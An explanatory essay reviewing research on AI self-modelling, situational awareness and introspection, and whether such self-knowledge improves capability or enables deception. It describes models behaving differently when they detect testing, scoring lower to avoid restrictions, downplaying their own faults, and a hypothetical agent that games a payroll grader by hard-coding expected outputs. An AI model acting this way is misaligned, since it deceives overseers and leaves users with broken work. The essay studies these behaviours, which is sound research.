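# Does self-knowledge make AI systems more capable, or only better at deception?

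## What do self-modelling and situational awareness mean, and what counts as a gain in capability?

Self-modelling means that a system forms or uses information about itself. A robot does this when it learns the length of its own arm, as does a chatbot when it estimates its chance of getting a sum right before answering. Situational awareness, a term from AI safety research, means a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. Safety researchers usually treat such knowledge as a precondition for deception, since a system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only during the test. The same knowledge might also make a system better at ordinary work, but whether it does, and by how much, depends a good deal on how one defines self-knowledge and improvement.

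### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply, using adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Those examples include papers and code about language models, so a model can pick up facts about language models before anyone asks it about itself. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. This process relies only on the score, so if the scoring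 has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking.

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit is its context window, which developers count in tokens (pieces of words). Text that falls outside the window, including the model's own earlier work, does not affect the next reply unless other software puts it back.

That software matters more and more, because a language model by itself answers and stops. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model receives a prompt and proposes an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or hits a limit. Some definitions are narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for an AI that makes plans and works with little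 or no human oversight. The software around the model is called the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components, including the available tools, the memory, the permissions, the checks on finished work and the rules for when to stop. The harness does not include the model's weights or the thing the agent is working on.

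An AI system can get self-knowledge through training, which stores it in the model's weights, or from the harness, which can add a line such as "12 of 40 tool calls used" to the context window. In the second case, the model learns nothing new, but the system as a whole has more information about itself.

### Self-models, situational awareness and introspection

A self-model is information inside a system that represents the system itself, such as its abilities, states or likely behaviour, and that the system can use. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) borrows an example from philosophy that shows why the last condition matters. The actor Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He has learned a fact about himself, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be this Brad Pitt.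 A language model can likewise hold detailed facts about a certain kind of model without applying any of them to itself.

Berglund and colleagues define situational awareness strictly. A model must understand in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and hold both pieces of knowledge as knowledge about itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a skill that comes in degrees, that of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the model and its context and using it to choose actions. This graded definition suits a question about capability better, since a little self-knowledge might already help with a task. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses the term much more broadly. Its "situational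 awareness" portion includes causal inference from a text and planning how to stack blocks, which a model could do well without knowing anything about itself.

Introspection is narrower than either. It is self-knowledge drawn from a system's own internal states, which an outside observer of its behaviour would lack. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for it:

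1. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate.
2. The description must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard network design) only because developers trained it to say so fails here.
3. The influence must run inside the network. Rereading one's own earlier output and drawing conclusions from it does not count.
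4. The model must have registered the state before putting it into words.

The fourth condition is hard to test. Suppose an experimenter nudges a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may start with "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because the nudge made that word likely, without having recognised anything beforehand. Lindsey concedes that the experiments provide only indirect evidence on this condition.

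Much useful self-knowledge doesn't require introspection. An agent can read a counter to find out how many tool calls it has left, and a model can learn from past scores that it is bad at long multiplication.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

It helps to sort self-knowledge by what it is about, because the kinds come from different places and may help with different things.

- Abilities: what the system can and cannot do, and how likely it is to succeed at the task in front of it. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, is one measure of this.
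- Remaining resources: how many tool calls, tokens, minutes or dollars the system has left. In an agent this usually comes from the harness.
- Identity and inner workings: which model it is, how its developers built it, and what is going on in the network while it works. Introspection belongs here, although it can also feed a judgement about abilities.
- Situation: whether the system is in training, in a test or in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, falls under this heading.

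*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject differently, into metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Social awareness concerns other minds, so it is left out here. The scheme has no separate category for a model's awareness of its remaining resources, and none of the fifteen tests in *AwarenessBench* measures it, perhaps because a model that only answers questions has few resources to manage. For an agent halfway through a long job, it may be the most practical kind of self-knowledge. The tests do separate three abilities that people easily confuse: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, recognising one's own writing, and telling an evaluation from ordinary use. Success at any one of them is weak evidence about the others.

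None of the four kinds implies consciousness. Ngo and colleagues warn against confusing situational awareness with the notions of awareness in philosophy or psychology, and Lindsey sets aside the question of subjective experience. The 2025 review also distinguishes a computational self-model from felt self-awareness. *AwarenessBench*, which has the same first author, nevertheless recommends awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because many theorists regard it as a prerequisite. That reason is insufficient, because a system could meet a prerequisite for consciousness and still not be conscious. For example, a thermostat's log of its own faults would be a very small self-model, but it would give us no reason to think the thermostat was conscious.

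### Why safety research joined the subject to deception

People who judge a model's outputs during training make mistakes. According to Ngo and colleagues, a model that has learned what its supervisors look for, and when they are looking, could choose to exploit those mistakes only when it predicts nobody will notice, and behave as intended otherwise. Penalties might then remove obvious misbehaviour but leave subtle misbehaviour in place.

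Berglund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety tests. A model that has read about a test in its training data, and can work out that it is now taking that test, might pass at the first attempt and act differently after release, without the testers noticing that the test had failed. They add that the most dangerous cases require bad goals and the ability to plan far ahead, as well as self-knowledge.

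Some of this is no longer hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning text that o3, an OpenAI model, produced during a test and that raises the possibility of being tested. They also cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual after receiving information that high scores would trigger restrictions. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on the quality of their evidence and rated the case for situational awareness "weakly implausible". The study with the soundest methods found evidence against it, and the two studies with positive findings could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The rating covers only systems up to mid-2025 and depends heavily on how strictly the studies are graded. Stricter grading gives "highly implausible", and more lenient grading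 could give "weakly plausible".

Early work recognised that self-knowledge could be useful. Ngo and colleagues note that a model choosing between courses of action would do better if it understood its own capabilities. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* (2023), the workshop paper that introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, grants that situationally aware models "can be more helpful", though "helpful" is a loose term.

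### Three things that "more capable" can mean

In a made-up example, an agent has 40 tool calls to repair three faults in a payroll program. Faults A and B each take ten calls, and the agent repairs each of them nine times in ten. Fault C uses up 30 calls, and the agent never repairs it. If the agent happens to start with C, it has ten calls left for one other fault, and it makes 0.9 repairs on average.

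Now suppose a change lets the agent repair C in 60% of its attempts. It still starts with C, and its average rises to 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 repairs. This is a gain in ability, in the sense that the agent can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

Suppose instead that the agent's skill stays the same, but it recognises that C is beyond its ability, leaves a note for a human engineer and uses its calls on A and B. It now averages 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 repairs. Its output has doubled because it makes better decisions, but it is no more able to repair C than before.

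The agent might instead work out that a grading program checks its repairs against a few fixed payslips. After dealing with A and B, it spends five calls on code that returns the expected figures for those payslips and no others. The grader counts C as repaired and records an average of 2.8 out of 3, but the true average is still 1.8 and the payroll still pays people the wrong amount. An agent can also raise its score without cheating, by recognising an exam and taking more care than usual.

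A count of repairs would rank the better decision (1.8) above the new ability (1.5), so we can't use the total to tell which of them happened. We can use the success rate on fault C at a fixed level of effort instead. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This definition is sensible, but it blurs the distinction between a better decision and a new ability because the allowance of tool calls is one of the conditions.

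Ability and decision are harder to tell apart on long jobs. A 200-step repair involves many choices about what to try and when to give up, so an agent that abandons dead ends sooner may finish a job it never finished before. One way to settle such a case is to give the old agent many more steps. The new agent has become more efficient if the old one eventually finishes, and has gained a new ability if the old one never does.

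### Three checks on the evidence

A gain that seems to come from self-knowledge may instead come from the computation and instructions that accompany it. An agent told to track its own progress writes more text and reads more instructions, and either could help by itself. Gertler and colleagues collect figures that show how large such effects can be while the model's weights stay fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on the same 50 programming tasks, though the comparison did not equalise computation. In another case, a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that did not work. The same model, given the same prompt in a fuller harness of several agents, spent six hours and $200 and produced a working game. The improvement may have come from better organisation or from spending roughly twenty times as much money. A convincing study of self-knowledge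 therefore holds tokens and attempts equal, and gives the comparison agent instructions of similar length about something else.

Even with computation held equal, a gain may not depend on the information being about the system itself. The agent that drops fault C may only have noticed that C would be hard for any programmer, in which case another model's estimate of difficulty would serve just as well. A network that learns to predict its own internal activity may benefit because any additional prediction task steadies its learning. Researchers can test for this by swapping in another model's estimates or an unrelated prediction target. If the gain survives, it did not depend on self-knowledge. Lindsey's second condition suggests a more direct test, which is to alter the fact about the system and see whether its behaviour changes. If an agent paces itself in the same way when its counter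 of remaining calls is false, it was not relying on the counter. A gain that does not depend on self-knowledge may still be useful to a developer, but it gives no reason to expect more from better self-knowledge.

A higher test score is a gain in capability only if real work improves too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real use, partly because some were trained on the test questions and partly because tests cover a narrow set of tasks. Uuk and colleagues found no study among their 19 with high external validity, meaning good grounds for applying its result outside the experiment. Self-knowledge makes the problem worse, because knowledge of the situation can raise a score directly, as it did with the payslips. Better evidence comes from outcomes that the system cannot anticipate, such as the results of hidden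 checks or whether a payroll pays the right amounts three months later.

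## Why would self-knowledge help with ordinary tasks?

Safety researchers have made two arguments that training will give models self-knowledge because self-knowledge is useful. Both come from writing about deception, where researchers use them to explain why a model would come to know anything about itself. Neither relies on measurements of ordinary work, so each has to be judged by the steps in its reasoning.

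### Picking the course likelier to succeed

Ngo and colleagues make their argument in a sentence about a "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for whatever rule a system follows in choosing its actions. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Many tasks leave a policy more than one course of action.
2. Which course is likelier to succeed depends partly on what the policy is good at.
3. A policy that understands its own capabilities can therefore pick the better course more often.
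4. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward.
5. So training on such tasks will tend to produce policies that use information about themselves.

They write only that future models "may" do this, and they give two parallel cases. A model that knows what it knows can give well-calibrated answers, and one that knows how machine-learning systems commonly fail can follow requests better.

A made-up case shows what the third step requires. An agent can mend a faulty program by patching it or by rewriting it. On half of its jobs a patch works 90% of the time and a rewrite 50%. On the other half a patch works 30% of the time and a rewrite 70%. An agent that always patches succeeds on 60% of jobs, as does one that always rewrites, while an agent that picks the better method every time succeeds on 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of success and E is the average over jobs, the gain from perfect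 knowledge is

E[max(p₁, p₂)] − max(E[p₁], E[p₂]).

This gain is never negative, and it is zero whenever one method is best on every job. But mistaken self-knowledge can do harm. An agent that picks the worse method every time succeeds on only 40% of jobs.

As with fault C in the payroll program, general knowledge of programming might be enough to make the choice. But language models may also need self-knowledge, because they learn which tasks are hard largely from what people have written about their own difficulties, and models have different strengths. A model that plans like a human programmer may set aside a day for something it could finish in a minute.

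The fourth step depends on how developers set the reward, because training teaches self-knowledge only where using it raises the reward. Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing is then always worthwhile, whatever the model knows about its limits. If a wrong answer instead loses a point and a blank still scores zero, a model's expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being right. It should answer only when p is above one half, so a good estimate of p improves its score.

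### Cotra's argument from training

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, starts from the training process. Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, argues that there is a "loss gradient" towards situational awareness. Loss is a measure of a model's errors, and the gradient is the direction of adjustment that reduces them. Her premises are roughly these:

1. Training adjusts a model in whatever direction lowers its errors or raises its reward.
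2. A model's circumstances, including how people train it and what they want from it, affect what it will see and which replies earn reward.
3. A model that understands those circumstances will therefore predict better and earn more.
4. So training pushes models towards understanding them.

Developers also encourage self-knowledge deliberately, because people would rather have a chatbot that admits it cannot know about events after its training ended than one that makes them up. Cotra expects self-knowledge to develop gradually, and compares the process to arithmetic, where small models had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4 and larger ones began to do something more like following a method.

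In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a model called Alex that can do scientific research by itself. Human evaluators would actively teach Alex that it is a machine-learning model, because knowing this makes it a better assistant. Its work would include designing and training models much like itself. Cotra thinks that hiding every clue about what it is from such a model would sharply reduce its economic value.

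The second premise is weak for pre-training. The text of an encyclopedia article about volcanoes is the same whichever network is predicting it. Facts about language models help a model predict articles about them, but knowing "I am one of them" adds little, much as Brad Pitt with amnesia could follow news about Brad Pitt without knowing that it was about him. Cotra infers that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had little situational awareness because it could not consistently predict text describing its own design and training. For the same reason, a model could pass that test without any idea that it was GPT-3. The premise is much stronger for reinforcement learning, where the model's actions determine what it sees next and people often judge the results.

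A larger problem is that earning more reward doesn't always mean doing better work. In *Situational awareness*, Cotra predicts that systems that understand precisely how people will evaluate them will earn more reward than systems that don't. That seems right, but an agent that fools a payroll grader also earns more reward, and Alex, in the 2022 essay, earns reward partly by telling people what they want to hear. Cotra's argument is therefore a good reason to expect capable models to have self-knowledge, but a weaker reason to expect that knowledge to make them better at their jobs. Neither argument includes an estimate of how large the advantage would be, and an advantage of a tenth of a percent would be consistent with both.

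### Six mechanisms

A real improvement would have to come about in some particular way. There are at least six candidates:

- Choosing which tasks to attempt. An agent that can estimate its chance of success can take the jobs it is likely to finish and pass the rest to a person or another program, as the payroll agent did with fault C.
- Spending limited resources. An agent that knows how many tool calls it has left can decide whether to start a long search or write up what it has. The same knowledge could help it stop before the money runs out.
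- Catching its own errors. A system that knows where it tends to go wrong can check those places closely and spend less time on the others.
- Learning more efficiently. Problems that a system always solves, or never solves, teach it little when training works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. A system that could tell which problems lie at the edge of its ability could practise on those.
- Becoming simpler through self-prediction. A network that must predict its own internal activity can reduce its prediction errors by making that activity more regular. A more regular network might then cope better with unfamiliar inputs, though this is a matter for experiment.
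- Handling tasks that refer to the system itself. Some jobs contain a blank that only a fact about the system can fill, such as its name or the size of its context window.

Choosing tasks and spending resources well would improve a system's decisions, while more efficient learning and simpler networks would change its weights and so could produce new abilities. Error-catching is harder to classify, but its effect can be large on long jobs. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. The agent would finish about 36% of such jobs (0.98⁵⁰). If it caught and repaired half of its mistakes, each step would go right 99% of the time and it would finish about 61%. Real mistakes tend to cluster and some are harmless, so the true effect could be smaller, but because mistakes add up over many steps, a modest amount of self-knowledge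 might matter more to an agent than to a chatbot.

### Tasks that refer to the system itself

Cotra gives the example of asking a model to write code that calls the model itself. The program sends text over the internet to the developer's servers and receives a reply. It needs the address of the service, a password, a message and the name of the model that should answer. A competent programmer can get nearly all of this from the documentation, which the model may have read during training.

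When a model writes a program meant to call that same model, it has to supply its own name. Most of its training text predates that name, so the documentation in it gives the names of earlier models. If the model uses the most familiar of these, the program may run without an error message and return sensible replies from the wrong model. More programming skill would not prevent this, because the model lacks a fact about itself. Cotra observed in early 2023 that models could write coherent code for the task but did not reliably know how to make the code call them. Ngo and colleagues cite a similar case in which a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address, and it invented code that called a large language model resembling itself. Those models are long out of date, but a model still needs its name for this task, and a developer can supply it by adding one line to the prompt.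 Cotra considers using a fact from the prompt a lesser feat than inferring it from training, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants working code.

To delegate work to copies of itself, an agent needs to know more than its own name. Ngo and colleagues include knowledge of how other copies might run in their description of high situational awareness, and suggest that a system with a limited running time could launch new instances to continue its plans. They have long-term goals in mind, but the same knowledge helps with ordinary work. Suppose an agent has 300 contracts to review and its context window holds 40. It needs at least eight copies, and to instruct them well it has to know what they share with it. A copy has the same weights, so it has the same skills and probably the same blind spots, which makes it a poor checker of the agent's work. But it can't see the agent's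 context window. If the client mentioned an hour ago that Scottish contracts follow different rules, the copy won't know this unless the agent passes it on. An agent that briefed its copies the way a human manager briefs colleagues who attended the same meeting would leave it out.

Tasks where self-knowledge helps are probably a small share of office work and a larger share of AI research. Even in AI research, most of the necessary knowledge is about models in general rather than about the system doing the task.

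### The good regulator theorem

The nearest thing to a proof that competent systems need models is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. With a thermostat, S might be the rate at which the house is losing heat, R the boiler setting and Z the indoor temperature. A regulator is optimal, in their sense, if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible. Formally, it minimises the entropy

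H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. A regulator is simplest if it contains no needless randomness. The theorem is that the responses of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's states, R = h(S). Each state gets exactly one response, and it is only in this sense that the regulator "is a model".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. Always producing A in that state would lower the entropy of the outcomes. With two outcomes, for example, moving from a 60–40 split to 70–30 lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The regulator therefore could not have been optimal. Every response that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, so choosing among those responses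 at random has no benefit.

John Wentworth (2021) complains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this is much less than the original paper's title suggests. A regulator that copies the state to its output counts as a model, and so does one that makes the same response in every state. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system, and it covers only the regulator's behavior. An optimal regulator acts as if it had worked out the system's state, but the proof doesn't require it to do so internally. The theorem also treats the most uniform outcomes as optimal even if they are bad, so a heating system that held a house at exactly 5°C all winter would count as optimal. Wentworth replaces uniformity with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes.

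He then proves that a regulator must have an internal model under four conditions:

1. It makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in at least two batches, and the regulator has to retain what it needs from the early batch until it acts.
3. Storage is costly, so it retains as little as possible.
4. The later batch can set many different problems, enough that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system would change the best action in at least one of them.

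The regulator must then retain information equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given the early information X. It could face different problems later, so it has to keep everything that could matter, and limited storage makes it drop the rest. No language model decides optimally or stores only the bare minimum, but the result is a reason to expect real systems to model the world when their tasks are varied and their memory is limited.

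In both versions, the regulator models the thing it regulates. Conant and Ashby conclude that a living brain must model its environment. A self-model follows only if the agent is part of the system it regulates. A delivery robot's best route depends on the roads and on its battery charge, so the battery is part of the system it has to manage, and an optimal robot's choices will vary with the charge. The width of its wheelbase never changes, so training can build suitable turns into the robot without the robot representing that width anywhere. Even on its broadest reading, then, the theorem requires information only about those features of the agent that vary and affect the best action. These include the number of tool calls an agent has left, but almost never the number of layers in its network.

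### Habits and harnesses

The wheelbase example illustrates a more general objection: trained habits can substitute for self-knowledge. An agent whose attempts at device drivers always failed in training may learn to hand such jobs to a person. It then acts as if it knew its limits, although it has only learned a response to the words "device driver". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and hardware, have produced many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. Their version of the theorem is about how an observer can interpret a successful agent, so it does not settle whether the agent itself contains a model.

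Even behaviour that looks like a response to testing may require very little self-knowledge. Ngo and colleagues describe digital organisms, small programs evolving in a computer, that came to recognise when an evaluation was under way. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. They need not have had a concept of themselves to do this. Ngo and colleagues accept that a model could similarly exploit flaws in its training just by detecting that different situations reward different behaviour.

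But habits fit the system as it was during training. If the developer later gives the agent a tool that makes device drivers easy, the habit of handing them over will persist until further training removes it. An agent that represented its own ability could stop handing them over once it read about the tool.

The other objection is that the harness can supply the information. It can state the model's name, count tool calls and keep a table of success rates for each kind of job. It can also make the decision, by sending device-driver jobs to a person before the model sees them. The model then contributes no self-knowledge, and a better model might add nothing. The main limit is that a harness can record only what is visible from outside the model, under categories that somebody thought to set up. A table of past results won't show that an unfamiliar job is going badly halfway through, even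 if the model's internal state does.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the agent and leaving the tasks as they were. The expected results differ:

| Change | Trained habit | Record in the harness | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers weaken one of the agent's skills and do not tell it | It attempts the same tasks as before | It attempts the same tasks until failures enter the record | It may turn some tasks down before failing at any |
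| They put false success rates in the record | Its choices stay the same | Its choices follow the false figures | Its choices follow the figures less closely |
| They delete the record | Its choices stay the same | Its choices get worse | Its choices stay much the same |

A model might also have a self-model in its weights that it learned from past results. This self-model would go out of date when researchers weakened a skill, just as a habit would, so detecting it requires a different test. A developer could tell an agent once that an update has made it unreliable at sums with more than four digits. If the agent has a self-model it can use, that one sentence should affect many decisions. The agent should use a calculator to add up invoices, leave more time for checking a budget, and warn a user who asks for a quick total. An agent that relied on habits would need separate training for each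 of these changes. As a control, telling the agent the same thing about another model should not affect these decisions.

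## How accurately do current models know themselves?

Self-knowledge can help with a task only if it is accurate. A harness can count tool calls exactly, but much of the useful information about a system has to come from the model, and models are often wrong about themselves.

The first large test of models' self-knowledge was the Situational Awareness Dataset. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the full version in 2024, in *Me, Myself, and AI*. It has about 13,000 questions in seven categories, such as whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour and tell a test from real use. The researchers gave it to 16 models and found that general knowledge only partly predicted the score, so a model could know a lot about the world but little about itself. Those models are now long out of date. Later researchers have mostly tested whether a model can predict what it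 will do, which is a narrower question that they can check for any model.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, test whether models can predict if an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They run a model several times on the original prompt and on the edited one, and record whether its usual answer changes. Separately, they show the model both versions and ask whether the edit would change its answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading fact, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both models predicted that the edit would make no difference.

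Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified what determined its answer to a problem about a 360-piece jigsaw. The prompt asked how many hours the puzzle would take, then asked for a smaller number than the calculation gave. The model ignored the second request and correctly answered "1" in all five attempts. When the researchers asked which part of the prompt mattered most to its answer, it chose the request it had ignored. Removing that request never changed the answer, while removing the conversion to hours changed it every time, usually to 60. The model's explanation was plausible, since such a request ought to affect the answer, but it didn't match the model's actual behavior.

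The benchmark has nine types of question, and raw scores on them can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore define skill as

skill = s − b,

where s is the model's score and b is the score of a simple guess that ignores the details of each example. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged +0.147, and the rankings did not simply follow general ability.

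This number may understate or overstate self-knowledge. The highest possible skill is 1 − b, so a model facing a 95% baseline could never exceed +0.05, however accurate its self-knowledge. Two of the nine question types have a baseline of zero, so any success on them counts as skill. One asks the model to predict its whole output, and the other asks it to write an edit that would change its answer. Neither necessarily requires much self-knowledge. For example, changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem would change almost anyone's answer.

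Three small open models show nearly all their skill on those two types. Averaging the published results for the other seven types gives −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B and −0.01 for Qwen3-8B, so none beats the simple guess on average. Bad formatting causes some of the shortfall, because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong.

### Describing general tendencies

A model that fails to predict a single answer might still predict how often it behaves in a certain way. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including discrimination, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. Each evaluation is split into conditions. For example, one measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and each exam subject is a condition. The model predicts its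 own rate for each condition, and the paper correlates these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that there was no such relationship.

They tested nine models, among them Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran those three both with and without extended reasoning. The average correlations were:

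| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only an outline of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, given the same outline | +0.16 |
| The model describes itself, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | +0.28 |
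| Other models describe themselves, after seeing the same questions | +0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general, since the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as its own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about such assistants, and repeat it when asked about themselves.

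This is not because models all behave alike. The researchers estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation in some agent tests was specific to the model, so a model had much to learn about its own behavior. These tests made prediction difficult, though, because the model saw only the opening of a long interaction. For exam accuracy, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. Other models' accuracy predicted a model's exam results far better than its own forecast did, with a correlation of +0.83 compared with +0.43. An agent choosing which tasks to attempt might therefore do better using a table of other models' results than relying on its own opinion.

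A model could also have self-knowledge that its descriptions don't show. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to a disagreeing user 0% of the time in every subject, and a constant answer gives a correlation of zero. Models generally played down their faults, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Training that discourages a model from admitting to misconduct could produce this pattern even if the model had better information. When the researchers asked which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, so the model didn't have to admit to a particular rate, the correlation rose from +0.04 to +0.22. This is still low, and knowledge of AI assistants in general may account for much of it.

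After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, the self-predictions of models that had seen the questions still correlated with those models' behaviour (+0.12). This small remaining correlation looks more like self-knowledge, although it might only reflect a better reading of the questions.

### Does a model have inside information?

The case for introspection rests largely on an earlier experiment. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character of a reply or whether a number would be even. Asking for a property matters because a model asked to predict its whole answer could simply answer the question. The models also had to respond without writing out any reasoning.

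Before this training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of questions, although it had to predict the same properties of its behaviour as in training.

To test whether models use information about themselves that an outside observer lacks, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then compared how well each predicted it. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model in general. They also changed a trained model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions followed the new behaviour, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts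 about the old one. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by first working out the answer internally.

The ability did not extend to long outputs such as stories, and training it produced no clear gain on the Situational Awareness Dataset.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does merely because a model resembles itself more than any other model does. A fair test would compare the model with another that is nearly identical to it.

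Their own test has this feature. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, so that one is grammatical and the other is not. A network assigns a probability P to any piece of text, which gives a direct measure of its preference for sentence S₁ over sentence S₂:

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers also ask the model which sentence is better English and calculate a second measure, M, from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model can introspect, its M should match its own D better than the D of a nearly identical model. They test this on 21 open models, some of which differ only in the random numbers their training started from, and run a similar experiment on predicting the next word.

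They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one model's M matched the other's D, and a model's M matched its own D no better than this similarity would predict. Even within a single model, the two measures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both methods usually gave the right answer about the grammar, so the models had understood the question.

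This weakens the case for introspection but does not overturn the earlier result, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had found little self-prediction without such training. It also remains possible that models predict their behaviour by working through their own answers, as Binder and colleagues propose. A model that did this would predict a near-identical model well too, because the two would usually give the same answer. The natural next step would be to repeat the cross-prediction experiment, replacing GPT-4o with a model nearly identical to Llama. If that model predicted Llama as well as Llama did, similarity would explain the 17-point advantage.

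Zeng and colleagues ran a comparison like Binder's and got mixed results. They trained small models to predict how often an edit would change an answer. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but Qwen and GPT-OSS were each better than the other at predicting their own. Qwen's skill at predicting itself was 0.129, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS's skill at predicting itself was 0.125, against 0.085 for Qwen predicting GPT-OSS. If models do have inside information about themselves, the advantage it gives is small enough for a more capable model to overcome.

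### Detecting an implanted concept

Comparisons between models can only suggest that a report comes from inside the network. Lindsey intervenes there directly, by planting a known concept in a model's internal activity and checking whether the model reports it. The procedure, which he calls concept injection, has four steps:

1. Record the network's internal activity as it is about to answer "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust". Subtract the average activity for other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents the concept of dust.
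2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. While it responds, add the numbers for "dust" to the activity at one layer of the network. In some trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the response is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the right concept, and if the report comes before any mention of the word.

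The order in step 4 rules out a model that merely notices itself writing about dust.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Claude Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials. Production versions of the models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so lucky guessing can't explain the successes. Lindsey also checked whether the injection simply made the model more likely to say yes, but it did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model also didn't seem to claim detections just as an excuse to mention the concept. It still succeeded in 18% of trials when a new prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

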